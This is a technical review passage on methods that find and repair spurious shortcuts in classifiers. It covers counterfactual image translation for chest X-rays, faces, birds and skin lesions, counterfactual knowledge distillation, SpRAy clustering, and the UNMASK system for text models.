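Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested CycleGAN on two sets of chest X-rays with known artifacts. In one set, they added a black dot to the center of 78% of the pneumonia images and 10% of the healthy ones, according to the sample counts, although the paper's text gives 90% for pneumonia. For the other set, they selected X-rays so that a medical device, such as a pacemaker, was visible in 91% of the images showing pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 9% of the healthy ones.

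For each set, they trained an ordinary classifier and a debiased one. The debiasing method, Group DRO, divides the training images into groups by class and artifact and gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. A classifier that labels everyone without a dot as healthy does badly on sick patients without dots, so this method pushes it to learn another rule. The debiased classifiers were more accurate on the groups that broke the pattern. Kumar and colleagues then trained a CycleGAN for each classifier, with a loss that rewards translations for reaching their target class.

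The usual measures of quality couldn't distinguish the two classifiers. On the images with dots, translation changed the ordinary classifier's output by 0.91 on average and the debiased classifier's by 0.96, and the translations were about equally similar to the originals. So the researchers trained a separate network, $d$, to detect the artifact, and measured how much its output changed between an image $x$ and its translation $x'$:

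$$\text{SCLS} = |d(x) - d(x')|$$

This measure, the Spurious Correlation Latching Score, was 0.80 for the dot with the ordinary classifier and 0.12 with the debiased one. For the medical devices, it was 0.76 and 0.22.

This is good evidence about the fourth premise, that what the translator changes is what the model uses. The dot distinguishes the pneumonia X-rays from the healthy ones whichever classifier is used. A translator that fully matched the pneumonia images would have to add a dot to at least 68 of every 100 healthy X-rays. The translator for the debiased classifier mostly left dots unchanged, so its discriminator evidently did not penalize the mismatch enough to prevent it, and whether the dot changed depended mainly on the classifier. A CycleGAN trained without a classifier would have been a useful control, because it would show how often the data alone cause the dot to change.

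The experiment is weaker as a test of discovery. The score requires a detector for the artifact, so someone must already know what the artifact is. The detector for medical devices also had an AUC of only 0.82, which makes its scores less reliable than those for the dot. Kumar and colleagues show convincing examples, including a healthy person's X-ray in which translation enlarged the existing dot. But they didn't ask anyone who was unaware of the dot to identify what the classifier was using from the images.

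### Checking a counterfactual with other classifiers

*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) uses detectors for many attributes, whereas a detector for dots finds only dots. The method makes a counterfactual for one classifier, such as a smile detector, and runs it through classifiers for other attributes. If the output for arched eyebrows changes too, the smile detector's output may depend on the eyebrows.

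Their images come from an autoencoder and not from an unpaired translator. The encoder turns a photograph into a code $z_0$, and the decoder $D$ turns codes back into images. To lower the output of the base classifier $f_b$, the method moves the code against that classifier's gradient:

$$z_\lambda = z_0 - \lambda\,\frac{\partial f_b(D(z_0))}{\partial z}$$

The step size $\lambda$ increases until the output has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise again. If $x$ is the image decoded from the original code and $x'$ is the counterfactual, the relative change of another classifier, $f_1$, is

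$$\frac{f_1(x') - f_1(x)}{f_b(x') - f_b(x)}$$

If the smile output falls from 0.9 to 0.3 while the eyebrow output falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the relative change is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. A value near 0 means the second classifier's output barely changed, and a negative value means it moved in the opposite direction.

Cohen and colleagues planted a shortcut in a smile classifier by adding 0.3 times the output of an eyebrow classifier to its output. In their example photograph, the relative change for eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97, and the eyebrows visibly changed. This was an easy test, because they detected the shortcut with the same eyebrow classifier they had added.

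They also found relationships that nobody had planted. Counterfactuals for a pointy-nose classifier affected the outputs for smiling, arched eyebrows and rosy cheeks, although pointy noses and smiles were only weakly correlated in the training labels. These may be unsuspected shortcuts. However, the face classifiers shared every layer except the last, so a change that disturbed the shared layers could have moved several outputs together. Repeating the test with separately trained classifiers would help rule this out.

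The method can also check whether debiasing worked. In a standard test, photographs show waterbirds mostly against water and land birds mostly against land, so a classifier can use the background as a shortcut. Cohen and colleagues measured how strongly counterfactuals for three bird classifiers affected a separate classifier for water backgrounds:

| Training method | Relative change, water classifier | AUC for waterbirds |
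|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Group DRO | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.42 | 0.65 |

Just Train Twice trains a model, then trains again with more weight on the examples the first model got wrong. The classifier with the lowest relative change was the most accurate, and the one with the highest was the least. But the value for Group DRO is still well above zero, and the table can't show whether the bird classifier still uses the water or the water classifier also reacts to the birds.

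Flawed detectors can miss a shortcut too. If a "beach" classifier actually detects cows, its output won't change when the beach does. The autoencoder may also be unable to alter some features, and Cohen and colleagues report that theirs had difficulty with birds. Their 40 face classifiers cover more features than a single artifact detector, but they can't identify a feature that has no classifier.

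### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Medical audits come closest to the hardest task. In 2021, University of Washington researchers examined AI models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Kumar and colleagues cite this work as an example of an accurate model that relied on medical devices and lettering in the images instead of signs of disease.

In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) examined five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless lookalikes. They used generative models to alter photographs until a classifier's prediction changed, and dermatologists described the differences. The classifiers responded to pigment patterns in the lesion, which dermatologists also use. They also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the color balance of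 the photograph, which have little bearing on whether a lesion is cancerous.

This is better evidence of discovery than a score from an artifact detector, because the physicians described whatever they saw. It is also harder to verify, because nobody knows all the features that the five classifiers use, so we can't tell how many the physicians missed. Individual findings are easier to check. For example, we can shift the color balance of a real photograph in a photo editor, without changing the shape of the lesion, and see whether a classifier's output changes.

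The eyeliner that Lang and colleagues' panel noticed is a similar case. In both projects, people with medical knowledge had to decide whether a feature was spurious. You can't tell from the images alone, since a classifier that uses pigment and one that uses skin texture produce equally valid counterfactuals.

### Repairing a classifier without naming the shortcut

People usually look for shortcuts because they want to remove them. A method called counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CFKD, does this by collecting false counterfactuals, the altered images that belong to the new class only according to the classifier. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, give an example with a hair-color classifier trained on photographs in which few of the blond people are men. ("Clever Hans" was a horse that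 seemed to do arithmetic but was really responding to unintended cues.)

The search for a "not blond" version of a blond woman sometimes produces a blond man. The classifier labels him "not blond", but a teacher, either a person or another model, recognizes that he is blond. The counterfactual is therefore false, and the method adds the image to the training data with the label "blond". After repeating this search across the whole dataset, the method retrains the classifier. Each false counterfactual supplies a combination of features, such as blond hair and male, that was rare or missing in the data. True counterfactuals mostly fall into groups that already have plenty of examples, so the method discards them.

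The teacher only has to answer "is this person blond?" and doesn't have to notice that sex is the shortcut. CFKD therefore doesn't rely on the fifth premise, that a person reads the change correctly. In principle, it could remove a shortcut that nobody suspected without anyone learning what it was, although someone could look through the false counterfactuals to try to identify it.

Ordinary validation accuracy can't show whether the repair worked if the validation images contain the same shortcut. Bender and colleagues instead use feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts as true:

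$$\text{feedback accuracy} = \frac{\text{true counterfactuals}}{\text{all counterfactuals}}$$

This should rise as the classifier's criteria for the class move closer to the teacher's. Improvement depends heavily on the teacher's knowledge. On the synthetic squares, where the background is the shortcut, classifiers improved with a human teacher, with a network trained on unbiased images, and with a rule that checked whether the changed pixels lay in the relevant region. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier's performance to chance.

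The repair also depends on the method that makes the counterfactuals. The table shows average group accuracy, the mean accuracy over the four combinations of class and shortcut. A classifier that relies entirely on the shortcut scores about 50%.

| Images | No repair | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 88.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiling faces with a tag | 51.4% | 79.4% | 62.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
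| Tissue from two hospitals | 55.3% | 55.3% | 48.4% | 50.8% | 78.7% |

Only SCE, the smoothed search, helped on all three datasets. Retraining is a practical test of an explanation, because counterfactuals that miss the shortcut are unlikely to remove it. ACE evidently exposed the tag on the smiling faces but not the background of the squares. In the examples Bender and colleagues show, SCE's counterfactuals for hair color added or removed makeup before repair and changed the hair afterward.

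Bender and Morik tried CFKD with DiDAE, which edits an image's representation along separate directions. They measured how far the repair closed the gap between the original accuracy and 100%. On the squares, DiDAE closed 83% of the gap with directions matched to known features and 76% with directions found without labels, compared with 89% for SCE. The squares were an easy case for DiDAE because its directions came from a network trained to recognize the four features that generate the squares. On hair color, DiDAE closed 20% and SCE 23%.

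Those results also show that flip rates poorly predict how useful counterfactuals are for repair. On hair color, 92% of SCE's counterfactuals flipped both the classifier and a distilled copy, compared with 42% of DiDAE's, yet the repairs were about equally good. On the squares, DiDAE's flip rate was only 17.5%, but its counterfactuals removed most of the error.

### Detection and repair with very little data

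In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a reproducibility study that compared CFKD with four other repair methods. Both had also worked on the 2025 paper, and the two papers share some results, so the 2026 study isn't an independent check.

They made the problem difficult on purpose. Four of their five datasets had only 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the symmetric versions, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of images, so each of the two groups that broke the pattern had eight training images and two validation images. In the asymmetric versions, the shortcut was uninformative within one class, and only one group was this small. On the symmetric squares, validation accuracy did not reveal the unrepaired classifier's failure. The classifier scored 97.5% on validation images but 51.1% on a balanced test set and 1.8% on its worst group.

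Besides Group DRO, the study included Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group. The other two methods use concept directions. P-ClArC removes the shortcut's direction from the network's activations, and RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it. All four methods need to know which images contain the shortcut, and in the main comparison they received the correct answer for every image. These are the average group accuracies:

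| Dataset | No repair | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
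| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Tissue, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Ovarian follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

The follicle images contain a natural shortcut because follicles tend to be larger at later stages of growth, although the number of cell layers defines the stage. CFKD did best in six of the nine cases and second best in two. On the asymmetric tissue images, it left average accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

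CFKD had no labels for the shortcut, but it got correct answers from a teacher, which in these experiments was a network trained on data without the spurious correlation. Anyone who had such a network could use it in place of the faulty one, so a real application would need a human expert as the teacher. SCE made four counterfactuals for each training and validation image, so the expert would have to judge about 4,000 images for each of the smaller datasets.

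Delzer and Bender also tested whether the other methods could get their labels from automatic detection. They used Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which makes an attribution map for every image and groups similar maps. If one group highlights mouths and another highlights watermarks, the classifier probably uses a different strategy for each group of images.

SpRAy identified the shortcut almost perfectly for the squares. For the symmetric smiling faces, it put 30 unsmiling people into the group with bold watermarks, but only 6 of them belonged there. For hair color, it produced no usable groups. SpRAy failed in the last two cases even though the researchers knew what they were looking for and picked out the groups by hand from plots. They did this by hand because automatic clustering almost never worked, and they doubt that someone without their knowledge could have obtained the same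 results.

Errors in detection carried over into the repair. When RR-ClArC used SpRAy's labels instead of the correct ones, its accuracy fell from 68.7% to 57.0% on the symmetric smiling faces. On the follicles, it fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, which is worse than no repair.

SpRAy found two patterns that nobody had planted. Some tissue images had a black bar across them, and all of these were in the healthy class in the symmetric training data. The photographs for the hair-color task formed groups by background color. Delzer and Bender considered further experiments on these patterns outside the scope of their study, so it is unclear how much either pattern affected the classifiers' decisions.

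### False alarms

A black bar that appears only in images of healthy tissue is a real difference between the classes, but a classifier may not use it. Image translation also shows differences that the model doesn't use, so an auditor who reports every visible change as a shortcut will get false positives.

Being male and having a big nose were strongly correlated in both the training labels and the predictions of Cohen and colleagues' face classifiers. But counterfactuals for one attribute had little effect on the classifier for the other, so the classifiers apparently didn't exploit the correlation. A plain translator between people with and without big noses would have to change the apparent sex of many faces to match the data, and an auditor could easily conclude from those changes that the nose classifier was biased.

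There doesn't seem to be a good estimate of how often image translation raises such false alarms. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a system for text, gives some idea of how large the problem can be, because it separates patterns in the data from patterns that a model uses. It names a possible shortcut and then edits the input, which is the opposite order from a translator.

In the first stage, a language model reads unlabeled training examples and proposes surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text. Statistical tests then keep the patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another.

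The next stage checks whether the classifier uses the pattern. A quick screen looks at texts that contain the pattern but have a different label. If the classifier is more likely to give these the associated label, a language model rewrites some texts to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. For a text $x$, its edited version $x'$ and the associated label $y$, the effect on the classifier is

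$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x') - p(y \mid x)$$

A clearly negative average means that removing the pattern makes the classifier less likely to choose the label.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Of ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, BERT used nine and RoBERTa used six, so reporting all ten as shortcuts would have produced one false alarm for BERT and four for RoBERTa.

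The models didn't use every strong correlation. When the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high, but neither model relied on this pattern.

On two sets of film reviews, none of the 13 patterns that had enough examples to test had a significant effect on BERT. The patterns were mostly words that express an opinion, and the edits had to preserve that opinion. BERT therefore didn't depend on those particular words, but it presumably still responded to the opinions they expressed.

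*UNMASK* also helped repair a classifier of toxic comments. Six of the ten patterns it found contained words for groups of people, and together these six covered six of the eight groups that human annotators had labeled. Using nine of the patterns to balance the retraining data raised BERT's accuracy on its worst group from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% with hand-made labels.

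These results are strong evidence that the method can confirm suspected shortcuts, but weaker evidence that it can find unsuspected ones. The main patterns in the sentence task were word overlap and negation, which researchers had described years earlier. The training data of the language model that proposed the patterns may well have included those descriptions. The method also can't find a shortcut that is hard to write as a short test, such as a general bias towards a topic or style. Image translation, by contrast, can show a feature in a picture even when nobody knows how to put it into code.

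Rewriting a sentence, like editing an image, can change more than the intended pattern. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. *UNMASK* also removes several patterns together when they occur in the same text, so the measured effect can overstate the importance of each one. On the toxic comments, BERT seemed to use all ten patterns when the edits could remove several at once, but only nine when each edit had to remove one pattern and keep the others.
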